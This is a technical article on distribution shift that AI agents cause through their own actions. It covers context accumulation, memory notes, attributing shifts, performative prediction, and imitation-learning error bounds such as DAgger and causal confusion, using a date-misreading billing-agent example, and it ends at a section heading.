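# Distribution Shift That an AI Agent Causes Through Its Own Actions

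## How an agent's actions change the inputs it later receives

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. The cause is usually outside the model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction system that learned from summer driving and then encounters snowy roads.

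An AI agent can also cause a distribution shift through its own actions. An agent is a model, today usually a large language model, that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Each result depends in part on the agent's earlier actions, so an early mistake can lead to situations that training never covered, even if nobody else has changed the task, the software or the data.

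### The loop and its vocabulary

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has seen so far to its next action. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. A language model's context is the text it reads before its next step. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the context holds every message, every file the agent opens and every command's output, according to Anthropic's user guide. The software that runs the loop, executes the tool calls and assembles the context is called the harness. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the harness from the agent in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-running agents, because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

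Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, write the loop of a coding agent down compactly. Before turn t the trajectory is

τ = (system prompt, user request, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where r is a piece of reasoning, a an action and o the observation that comes back. The policy π then draws the next reasoning and action from a probability distribution that depends on all of τ. Only the two items at the front exist before the agent starts. Everything after them is either the model's own writing or the environment's reply to it.

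The reference distribution means the situations that someone compares an input with to decide whether it is unfamiliar, usually those in the training data or in a set of successful runs.

### Routes from action to input

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a billing report. At step 3, the agent opens a data file with dates such as 04/03/2026, which means 4 March, but the agent reads it as 3 April. It records in its notes that dates are month-first, then edits a shared date-parsing file that several other programs use. By step 30, the agent is receiving test output unlike anything in its training: invoices due before their issue date, crashes where the parser reads 25 as a month, and failures in payroll code unrelated to the request.

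The misreading first re-enters the agent's input as text the agent wrote itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent builds its prompts. The harness appends each piece of reasoning, tool call and tool output to the previous prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This saves money because the servers can reuse earlier computation, but it also means that the harness does not edit earlier text. When a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex adds a message about the change where it can and leaves the earlier message alone. A wrong sentence from step 3 is therefore still in the input at steps 4, 5 and 6, and a later correction would be added after it without replacing it.

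Most of an agent's context is tool output. Lindenbauer and colleagues found in preliminary trials that observations made up about 84% of the tokens (word fragments) in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) reports a run in which a research agent had to compare eight long review documents. After five turns, the contents of those files made up 96.3% of its 335,279-token context, and the agent's own reasoning made up 1.7%. The prompt had named the eight files, so the agent had little choice about what to read. A coding agent in a large repository mostly chooses for itself. If it has settled on month-first dates, it will search for month-first code and may never open the documentation page that specifies another format, so a small amount of its own text determines what fills the rest of its context. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) explains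 that standard training on demonstrations scores the model on predicting the agent's words and commands, but not the environment's replies.

The edit to the shared file affects later inputs by a different path, outside the context. *AgentSentry* (2026), a paper on defending agents against malicious instructions in tool results, uses notation that separates the two paths. The model maps a context c to an action a. After the action, one function updates c, which includes the dialogue, tool outputs and memory, and another updates o, the state of the outside environment, such as a file system or a calendar. Restarting the agent with an empty context removes the misreading from c but leaves the damaged parser in o. People also see o, so a payroll clerk whose tests have started to fail may write to the agent about it, and that message is another input that the agent's action produced. *When Both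 Sides Adapt* (2026) treats user and model as a two-sided system in which the model influences the distribution of inputs it later receives.

Errors persist longest in notes and summaries. Context windows are limited, so harnesses compress old material, and what remains depends on the compression method. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested one method that keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces tool outputs more than ten turns old with a placeholder. In the billing example, the raw dates from step 3 would disappear at turn 14, while the sentence that misdescribes them would stay. In their other method, a language model summarizes the oldest 21 turns, and the latest ten are kept whole. Each new summary uses the previous one as part of its input, so a claim can pass from summary to summary long after the evidence for it is gone. Neither method necessarily lowers performance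 on average. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-Coder 480B, solved 54.8% of a standard set of software problems with old outputs hidden and 53.4% with all outputs kept, though hiding old outputs lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in reasoning mode from 40.4% to 36.4%.

An agent can change the inputs it receives in later sessions by saving notes to a file. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Claude Code now saves memories automatically, where users once had to ask for it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) quotes notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had kept after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, including one that marks a wall as confirmed solid along its whole length. A correct note keeps the agent from testing the wall repeatedly, but if the note is wrong, a later session that relies on it will not try the wall again and so will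 not collect the observation that would refute it. For a similar reason, an Anthropic engineer who built a multi-agent coding system told the planning agent to leave out detailed technical decisions, worried that a mistake in the specification would cascade into the code.

A shift that arises through one of these routes can cause further shifts through the others, which is why *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes cascading shifts in agents that use tools. In a passive classifier, by contrast, one unusual image does not affect how the next is processed.

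### Who caused the departure?

In another version of the story, the agent reads the dates correctly at step 3, but at step 12 a colleague working on American invoices switches the shared file to month-first. The test output at step 30 can be identical to the output in the earlier version.

In a harder, mixed case, an outside change leads to the agent's error. The company's data supplier has always sent dates in an unambiguous format, such as 2026-03-04, but overnight it switches to 04/03/2026. The agent wrongly guesses that the month comes first, and the rest happens as in the original story.

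We can distinguish self-induced shift from external novelty by asking whether the same departure from the reference distribution would occur if a reference policy, one that behaves as that distribution assumes, acted in the same world. The departure is self-induced if it would disappear and external if it would remain. "The same world" means the same starting state, the same independent outside events, and the same ways in which people and programs respond to what the agent does. Other events can differ, because some of them are responses to the agent. For example, if a colleague edits the parser because the agent has just broken it, the edit counts as an effect of the agent's actions even though a person made it, since the colleague would have had no reason to make it under the reference policy.

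In symbols, let d(π, w) be the distribution of inputs when policy π acts in world w, and let π* and w* be the reference policy and the world in which it normally works. The path from the familiar d(π*, w*) to the observed d(π, w) has two legs:

d(π*, w*) → d(π*, w) → d(π, w)

Only the world changes on the first leg, and only the policy changes on the second. The first leg has zero length when the agent misreads an unchanged file. The second has zero length when the colleague intervenes and the agent behaves just as the reference policy would. In the mixed case, both legs have nonzero length. The strange-looking dates are external because any policy would have met them. The broken payroll tests are self-induced if the reference policy would have checked the format before editing anything.

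That last conclusion depends on which change comes first. If the policy changes first, while the dates are still unambiguous, the agent makes no mistake, so the supplier's change accounts for all the damage. Both the supplier's change and the agent's guess were necessary for the outcome, and no calculation can divide the blame between them. Holding the world fixed and changing the policy is a convention that suits a developer, who can retrain the agent but can't control the supplier.

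Krueger and colleagues (2020) made a similar distinction between "auto-induced" shift and shift that would happen even without the learner. Removing the agent is too crude a comparison here, because without an agent there is no repair or test run to examine. "Auto-induced" shift is also a broader category, because it includes welcome changes, such as when a collision alarm works so well that drivers crash less often and the alarm's own data change. A coding agent that repairs the report properly also changes its later inputs, but this is not a departure because the reference policy would have changed them in the same way. Published lists of shifts do not always separate those an agent causes from those it doesn't. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents' own actions can create feedback loops, then lists changes in outside tools' interfaces together with contexts longer than those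 seen in training, which an agent can cause just by working for a long time.

Whether a shift counts as self-induced can depend on the choice of reference. Against expert demonstrations, both the original misreading and the mixed case count as self-induced, because a careful programmer would have scrolled down until a date such as 25/03 made the format clear. If the reference is instead the agent's own training runs, the reference policy is the agent itself, and swapping it in changes nothing. The same agent, given the supplier's new format, would be just as likely to guess wrong again, so the broken tests count as external novelty. In the unchanged world, the distribution has not shifted at all, though the run may be rare if the agent did not regularly misread dates in training.

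Successful runs are an awkward reference because they are selected by outcome, and no single policy necessarily produces that set of runs. Runs in which a colleague broke a shared file halfway through will often have failed and been excluded, so the set reflects good luck as well as good conduct. It still includes runs in which something went wrong but the agent recovered, so some problems the agent caused will look normal.

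### Whether to call it a shift

Some researchers would not call it a "shift" when an agent's inputs change only because the agent moves through its environment. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five components: the starting state, the mechanism that turns states into observations, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics that lead from one state to the next, and the reward. Each component has its own generating function, and a distributional shift requires at least one of these functions to change. In their example, obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, so the observations differ at every step but no shift occurs. If the obstacles switched to a new rule, such as moving randomly, the dynamics would shift.

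By that standard, the misread date causes no shift, because an agent's edits change files at step 30 just as they did in training. Even the colleague's edit counts as a shift only if colleagues did not interfere in the same way during training. Running the same model at lower numerical precision does count if it alters which actions the model chooses, because the policy's implementation has changed.

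Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes "feedback-driven covariate shift", which happens when the policy's own actions change its later inputs. Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in training and those in use, while the right response to each input stays the same. The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the next one nearly all the time. On the road, the car brakes once by mistake, takes its own braking as input, and keeps braking. Past actions can affect later inputs indirectly, by changing the state of the world, or directly, when the policy takes its earlier actions as input. A language-model agent usually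 affects its inputs in both ways, through the files it edits and through the earlier actions in its context. The policy drifts into states that the expert rarely visited and makes more errors there, so in the worst case total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

The disagreement is mostly about what to compare. Wibowo and colleagues compare two processes for given policy parameters, while Spencer and colleagues compare the states that two policies visit in one process. A formula that Wibowo and colleagues quote from earlier work covers both comparisons. It divides a trajectory's probability under one policy and one set of dynamics by its probability under another pair. If both start from the same distribution of states, the result is a product over all steps of two ratios, one of transition probabilities and one of action probabilities. The transition ratios all equal 1 when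 the dynamics are the same, so any difference comes from the policies, as in self-induced shift. If the policies are the same instead, any difference comes from the dynamics. The imitation-learning usage is more practical for studying agents that fail, because a model can fail on inputs it never learned from even if no generating function has changed. The stricter usage helps researchers avoid inferring from strange inputs that the world must have changed.

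A causal account of concept drift (the usual name for change over time in a stream of data) meets the same difficulty. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, describe data as the product of a graph in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise. They classify drift by the part of the graph that changes:

- Exogenous drift gives the variables at the roots of the graph a new distribution.
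- Endogenous drift changes how an internal variable responds to its causes.
- Target drift is that same change in the variable one wants to predict.
- Confounder drift changes a variable that influences both an input and the target.
- Structural drift adds or removes causal links.

Drifts with different origins can change the joint distribution of inputs and targets in similar ways but need different remedies. If the graph covers only the company's data pipeline, the agent's edit and the colleague's edit both count as endogenous drift, because the parser now turns the same string into a different date. To distinguish the two edits, the graph must include the agent's actions. The agent's edit is then a value produced by the existing mechanisms, while the colleague's edit comes from outside the graph.

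### The parallel in supervised learning

A similar problem arises in supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict outcomes from labelled examples. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and judge the model by its average loss on D(θ), the data it helps to create.

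A model can be the best fit for the data it produces and still have a higher loss than another model would have on the data that other model would produce. "Performative Prediction" illustrates this with a biased coin flip whose bias depends on a feature, with strength μ, and on the model's prediction, with strength ε. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a model that ignored its own influence would settle on a parameter of 0.2. Repeatedly retraining on the data that each model produces leads to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.22, where further retraining changes nothing. The loss, measured on the data each model produces, is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

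Perdomo and colleagues interpret D(θ) as the data distribution that results from intervening to set the model's parameters to θ while leaving the rest of the world as it was. Comparing D(θ) for two models is like comparing an agent's inputs with those a reference policy would receive in its place, but the timing differs. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which someone optimises a model and the distribution shifts once the model is in use. For an agent with frozen parameters, the input distribution can shift many times in an afternoon, within a single run.

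In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to data streams. They called drift caused by the model's predictions performative drift and all other drift intrinsic drift. Both can occur in one stream, and an ordinary drift detector cannot distinguish them, so their test deliberately varies the predictions and measures how the incoming data respond.

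## Theory: how small imitation errors grow over a trajectory

An agent can choose well at almost every step and still fail most long tasks. Distribution shift may be the reason, but a small, constant error rate can have the same effect, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps.

### Constant accuracy at every step

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the task length H at which the success rate has fallen to s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms:

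H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent gets each step right with independent probability p, it has a one-half chance of completing H = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. H is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so an agent that errs a tenth as often can handle tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

This model contains no distribution shift. The agent is as accurate at step 500 as at step 1, whatever it has done in between, so a success rate that falls with task length is not in itself evidence of shift. All-or-nothing scoring also hides the steps after a failure, where a self-induced shift would show. Once the agent has failed the task, its score is the same whether it gets 99% or 10% of the later steps right.

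If an agent with p = 0.99 notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and H rises from 69 to 693.

Success rates can also depart from the pᵗ curve for reasons unrelated to the agent's earlier errors. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with p = 0.999, and half are hard, with p = 0.981. The average per-step accuracy is 0.99, which would give a 13% success rate at 200 steps if all tasks were alike. The actual rate is 42%, because the agent still completes 82% of the easy tasks. If the success rate falls faster than pᵗ, earlier errors may be the cause, or the later steps of a task may be harder.

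### The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's actions from recordings, and the policy never acts during training. Tests on held-out recordings measure its accuracy in situations that the expert reached, not in those that the policy will reach itself. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, because of this mismatch, the bound on how much worse the learner can perform than the expert grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound in the following form.

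A task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J is a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

If the expert and the learner start in the same state and meet the same chance events, they stay in the same states, all of which the expert visits, until they first choose different actions. Since ε is an average over T steps, the probabilities of disagreement at the individual steps add up to Tε, so the probability that the two ever disagree is at most Tε. After they disagree, the learner may reach states that the expert never visits, where ε does not measure its errors. In the worst case, it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying T by Tε gives T²ε.

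With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If the extra cost grew only linearly, as Tε, it would be 0.1.

The value of 10 is an upper bound, and even a learner that never recovers from its first error can stay below it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses such a learner, which errs with constant probability ε. With the same numbers, this learner loses about 4.9 of 100 steps on average. The total cost can never exceed T, so the quadratic bound stops being informative once T reaches 1/ε, or 1,000 steps in this example.

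The quadratic growth is real, however. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, from 2006, in which a model learns to predict each output from the correct previous output, then has to run on its own predictions. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

or about 4.7 when T = 100 and ε = 0.001. The same formula describes a string of zeros and ones in which each digit determines the next. One slip reverses all the later digits, until another slip happens to reverse them back. Researchers who study text generation call this kind of mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to correct preceding text, while in use the model reads what it has written.

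After a slip in the string of digits, the model has the same small chance of error as before. It applies the right rule to the wrong digit, and all the damage occurs because the slip persists. A policy can also become less accurate once it reaches unfamiliar states. The T²ε bound covers both cases without distinguishing between them, so it doesn't predict self-conditioning, a language model's tendency to err more often when its context contains its own earlier errors.

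The bound depends on measuring ε on the expert's states. Spencer and colleagues restate the theorem in their account of feedback in imitation learning, but they define ε on the learner's own states. This appears to be a misprint, because they cite the original theorem and their later result for behaviour cloning measures error on the expert's demonstrations. Their version is true but much less useful, because a developer who has only recordings of the expert can't measure how often the learner errs in states it reaches itself.

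### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

If the trouble is that training covers the wrong states, a natural remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the right ones. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two methods that train over several rounds and slowly hand control from the expert to the learner. One needed a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks, and the other produced a random mixture of policies, some worse than others. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy. In its simplest form, which Ross and colleagues say often works best, it proceeds as follows:

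1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In another version, the expert takes over at random for some steps during data collection. This can help in early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise collect data in states that a better policy would never visit.

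If the billing agent that misread the date format was trained by behaviour cloning, its training data came from programmers who read the dates correctly, so nobody demonstrated what to do when the context contains a false note about the format. With DAgger, a programmer sees that context and supplies the next action, such as reopening the file and looking for a date that shows which format the file uses.

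The guarantee for such training rests on another theorem by Ross and colleagues. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement on the learner's own states, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The proof compares a run in which the learner controls the first t − 1 steps and the expert controls the rest with a run in which the learner also controls step t. The two runs differ only in who acts at step t, in a state that the learner has reached, so their expected costs differ by at most u times the probability that the learner and the expert disagree there. Going from full expert control to full learner control takes T such changes, which together add at most uTε to the expected cost.

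The quantity u measures how hard it would be for an expert to recover from one mistake. If a programmer could undo the billing agent's edit in three steps, u would be about 3, and with T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the bound would be about 0.3. If the agent deleted the only copy of the invoices, nobody could complete the task, so u would be close to 100 and the bound would be about 10 again. Training on the learner's own states removes one source of quadratic growth, the lack of information about those states, but it cannot make mistakes reversible.

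We still need to show that DAgger makes ε small, which isn't obvious because each new policy reaches new states. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a game in which the learner picks a policy and then receives a loss measured on the states that policy visits. Training on all past data means picking the policy that would have done best in the earlier rounds. If the loss function is strongly convex, this strategy has "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches or falls below that of the best single policy in hindsight as the rounds accumulate. At least one policy in the series must do as well as the average. If εₙ is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight over n rounds, then after roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, DAgger has produced a policy with a total cost of at most J(expert) + uTεₙ plus a constant.

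This version of the guarantee assumes unlimited trajectories in every round. It also depends on εₙ, which may be larger than the ε of behaviour cloning because the policy must learn to handle its own mistakes as well as the expert's normal states. The comparison between 10 and 0.1 assumes the same ε in both cases and u = 1. Developers of language-model agents have since adapted DAgger, although asking an expert about thousands of unusual situations is expensive.

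### When behaviour cloning is good enough

Engineers have often trained good policies by behaviour cloning alone, so the worst case doesn't always happen. Spencer and colleagues explain the variation by dividing problems into three regimes, which they illustrate with a drone learning to fly through a forest.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly (realizability), so with enough data both ε and T²ε fall to zero. In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the expert's policy, and it reaches some states that the expert never visits. No amount of recorded data can teach it how to recover there, so it needs an expert to query. In the intermediate "Goldilocks" regime, the learner also can't match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state with at least some small probability.

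A density ratio makes the last idea precise. Let C be the largest value, over all states, of the learner's frequency of visiting a state divided by the expert's frequency. No state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert, so an error rate of ε on the expert's states can become at most Cε on the learner's. Putting this rate into the uTε bound gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

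With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, a density ratio of 5 limits the extra cost to 1. A ratio of 50 raises the limit to 10, which equals the quadratic bound, so the expert's coverage no longer improves the guarantee.

C can easily be infinite for an agent whose state includes its whole context. A programmer who never misreads a date never produces a context with a false note about it, so more recordings of faultless work would not help the billing agent, but recordings of programmers who make mistakes and then correct them might.

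Spencer and colleagues also propose a method for the Goldilocks regime that uses a simulator instead of asking the expert more questions. The developer runs the learner in the simulator, estimates the density ratio for each state, and trains with more weight on expert examples from states that the learner visits often. This removes C from the bound but adds a term for errors in the estimated ratio. The method can't create expert examples for states that the expert never visited.

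Their experiments suggest that many published comparisons fall in the easy regime. They trained cloned policies on 25 expert trajectories for each of seven standard control tasks, and the policies mostly scored within the expert's range of variation. On a simulated running cheetah, the clone averaged 4,605 points and the expert 4,487. On a four-legged "ant", the clone averaged 3,353 and the expert 4,186, though the clone's scores varied widely. These results are good evidence that the benchmarks are poor tests of compounding error, but weaker evidence about practice, because imitation is unusually easy when the simulator gives complete state information and the expert is itself a trained network.

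A learner may also not need realizability. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) defines a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness, under which efficient imitation algorithms can avoid quadratic compounding even if no policy available to the learner matches the expert. The paper also criticises earlier analyses for assuming unlimited expert data, which is unrealistic when people must steer a robot by hand for each demonstration.

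### Why asking the expert sometimes does not help

Rajaraman and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations, N, instead of the error rate. They consider tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and let the right action depend on both the state and the time step. They prove that for any learning method, there is a task on which the learner's total performance falls short of the expert's by at least a constant times the smaller of T and |S|T²/N. This holds even if the learner can query the expert while it acts, as in DAgger.

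The proof uses a task in which any action other than the expert's sends the learner to a dead end, where it earns no reward for the rest of the run. Each time the learner takes the expert's action, the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution in which many states are rare, so N demonstrations will usually miss some of them. In a state missing from the demonstrations, the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess loses all the reward it could still have earned. Asking the expert questions during training doesn't help, because leaving the expert's path leads only to the dead end, where there is nothing left to learn. The learner gets the most information by following the expert's advice at every step, which gives it N ordinary demonstrations.

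This barrier is consistent with DAgger's guarantee. The dead end is designed so that even the expert can't escape it, so u is about T and the bound uTε becomes T²ε. DAgger improves on behaviour cloning in tasks where recovery is possible.

The barrier also strengthens the older theory, because every method has trouble on the trap task. Ross and Bagnell had constructed a task on which a policy with error rate ε has a loss that grows quadratically with the length of the trajectory, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves that task perfectly after a single demonstration. Ross and Bagnell's example therefore proved that a policy with a small error rate can do badly, but not that a sensible training method would produce such a policy.

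Knowing exactly how actions change the state helps, because the learner can then work out which actions would correct its course. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that falls short of the expert's performance by at most about |S|T^1.5/N, and they show that no method can improve on |S|T/N in general. Outside a simulator, few agents know exactly what their actions will do. A coding agent, for example, can predict the effect of editing a file much better than how a payroll clerk will react to the edit.

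### When task length drops out

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) credit Foster and colleagues (2024) with showing that a longer task need not make imitation worse if training minimises log-loss. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the action the expert took, and it is the usual training loss for language models.

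A simple case shows how length can drop out. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner must choose from a finite set of equally predictable policies, one of which is the expert's. A single disagreement with the recordings would have infinite log-loss, so the learner picks a policy that agrees with all of them. Now consider a bad candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere on a fraction δ of the expert's trajectories. It survives N independent demonstrations with probability (1 − δ)ᴺ, which soon becomes tiny. Adding up this risk over all M candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, the chosen policy satisfies

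δ ≤ ln(M/η) / N

The bound on δ does not depend on the number of steps in a trajectory. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, δ is at most 0.18%. The learner incurs extra cost only on trajectories where it deviates from the expert, so if the total cost of a trajectory is at most R, the expected extra cost is at most Rδ.

The dependence on length disappears under these conditions:

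- The set of candidate policies includes the expert's.
- The complexity of that set, here ln(M), does not grow with T.
- The range of the total cost, R, does not grow with T.

If the loss at each step can be as high as 1, then R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. Foster and colleagues also cover experts who sometimes choose at random, for whom the error may shrink only as 1/√N. The guarantee also requires demonstrations as long as the runs in which the policy will be used, so a policy trained only on 50-step demonstrations has no such guarantee at step 500.

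The bound without T is compatible with T²ε because the two analyses hold different quantities fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step, ε. The log-loss analysis fixes N, and longer demonstrations give the learner more examples of the same rule, so its error rate per step can fall as T rises. If a policy disagrees with the expert once on a fraction δ of trajectories, then ε = δ/T and T²ε = Tδ, which is the linear bound for R = T.

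The |S|T²/N barrier still holds for a related reason. In that setting, the expert may follow a different rule at every time step, so a task twice as long has twice as many rules to learn, and ln(M) grows in proportion to T. Multiplying by R = T gives the T² factor. With 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, |S|T²/N gives an extra cost of 50 out of 100. If the expert instead follows one rule at every step, the formula becomes |S|T/N and the extra cost falls to 0.5. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.

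A language model uses the same weights at every step, which makes the complexity condition plausible. The realizability condition is much more doubtful, particularly when the demonstrations come from people who had information missing from the model's input.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

All of these bounds count how often the learner disagrees with the expert. This makes sense when an action is a word or a button press, but not when it is the movement of a robot arm or a steering wheel. If the expert turns the wheel by 2.37 degrees and the learner turns it by 2.3701, that counts as a disagreement. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate certain smooth functions from n noiseless examples to within an error of about 1/n and still have an expected exact mismatch rate of 1, which makes the quadratic bound useless because ε = 1.

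They therefore measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's. One might expect small deviations to be harmless in a stable system, meaning one in which the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially. They prove otherwise. There are tasks in which the system is stable, both on its own and under the expert's control, but the learner's error in use is at least proportional to

1.05ᵀ × (achievable error on the expert's states)

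up to a cap that depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. The factor is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's data and returns a smooth policy that considers just the current state, with any random noise independent of that state.

In a one-dimensional version, let x be the learner's deviation from the expert's path. At each step the system multiplies x by either 1.05 or −1.05, and the learner cannot tell which from the demonstrations, because the expert never deviates. The learner adds a correction kx. Choosing k = −1.05 cancels the deviation in the first system but makes it 2.1 times as large at every step in the second. Choosing k = 0 lets it grow by 5% per step in both. Whatever the value of k, the deviation grows by at least 5% per step in one of the systems.

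This toy system is unstable without control. The actual proof needs at least two dimensions and uses two candidate systems, both of which are safe without control. But a smooth policy that copies the expert in the recorded directions must amplify deviations in an unrecorded direction in at least one of the two systems. In a simulation based on the proof, behaviour cloning controlled the system less well as training went on, even as its validation loss improved. Random actions outperformed every learned policy because the system's stability kept their effects from accumulating.

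Several changes to the policy or the data can avoid this result. A policy can commit to a sequence of four or eight actions before looking at the state again, or use more complicated forms of randomness, as diffusion policies do. Both worked better than plain behaviour cloning in the simulation. If the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, for instance by small random disturbances, behaviour cloning's error bound grows only linearly with T. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system would be unstable without the expert's control and has enough dimensions, the error can double at every step for any policy that learns from demonstrations alone.

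The exponential result doesn't contradict the bounds for discrete actions, because those assume that the learner can usually match the expert exactly. A language model often can, since it chooses from a finite vocabulary, so the 1.05ᵀ figure doesn't apply to a coding agent. But a coding agent still faces the underlying difficulty that demonstrations that never leave the right path may not show it how to return to that path.

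### Policies that read their own past actions

A policy that receives its own past actions as input may learn to repeat them, like Spencer and colleagues' braking car. Suppose that human drivers switch between accelerating and braking once every 50 steps. A policy that always repeats the last action would match 98% of the recorded actions without using any information about the road. Its few errors would all occur when a driver had to react to something, and once deployed it would never switch between accelerating and braking.

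De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) called this problem causal confusion. They argued that the policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's decision for its cause. One sign of this, they wrote, is that "access to more information leads to worse generalization performance" when the distribution shifts. For example, a policy that sees the history of actions can drive worse than one that doesn't. They proposed using targeted interventions to find out which inputs actually cause the expert's actions.

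Spencer and colleagues reply that the problem is ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback. A confounder is a variable that influences both an apparent cause and its apparent effect. The possible confounders in these experiments were the previous state and action, and the learner could observe both. With unlimited data covering every combination of previous action and road conditions, plain behaviour cloning would learn the right response to each. The failure comes from too little data or too restricted a model, either of which lets the policy's errors concentrate where they do the most harm. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results for behaviour cloning, and got reasonable performance by using stronger optimisation and different model classes.

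The two accounts give different advice only in some cases. If the learner can observe everything that influenced the expert, broader data should correct its tendency to repeat actions, without any need to discover a causal graph. Spencer and colleagues accept that if the expert acted on something hidden from the learner, even unlimited data would not be enough. Hiding the action history is rarely a good alternative, because a self-driving car needs it to drive smoothly, and a language-model agent without it would have no record of which files it had already changed.

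*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) analyses the case of the hidden cause for sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Suppose the two date formats were equally common, a colleague had always told the programmers in the training data which one the billing file used, and 95% of them wrote code to match. A model trained on their work correctly learns to treat code for month-first dates as strong evidence of a month-first file.

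Now the model acts as an agent, and nobody tells it the format, so it writes month-first code with probability one half. It then reads this code as part of its context, and if it treats the code as it treated the programmers' work, it becomes 95% confident that the file is month-first. Its own code is not evidence about the file, so in half of all runs it will be confidently wrong. Ortega and colleagues call such errors self-delusions. They can occur even if the model predicts the programmers perfectly, so a better fit to the same data would not help.

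The error lies in conditioning on an action that the model chose itself. If F is the statement that the file is month-first and a is the act of writing month-first code, then for a programmer who knew the format

P(F | a) = 0.95

For the agent's own choice, the right quantity is the probability of F after an intervention that sets the action, which causal theorists write with a "do" operator:

P(F | do(a)) = P(F) = 0.5

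The agent should still update as usual on what happens next. If it runs the code and the parser reads 25 as a month, that is real evidence about the file. But an agent that starts from 95% instead of 50% needs evidence 19 times as strong to change its mind.

Ortega and colleagues propose treating a model's own actions as interventions and its observations as evidence. They also show that training can teach this distinction if the error signal on actions comes from what the expert would have done in the learner's place. DAgger's labels have this form if the expert's advice accounts for what the learner can't see. If a programmer who knows the format simply writes "use day-first dates", the agent gets another answer it can't work out itself, but it could follow the advice "check the file for a day above 12".

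## Controlled experiments: changing what an agent reads about its own past

After an early mistake, an agent may become less accurate, or it may stay as accurate but have to work from a damaged file or a wrong total. The bounds for imitation learning don't distinguish these cases, but researchers can by rewriting the agent's history so that two runs have the same task and length but differ in what the context records about earlier steps.

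### A running sum with planted mistakes

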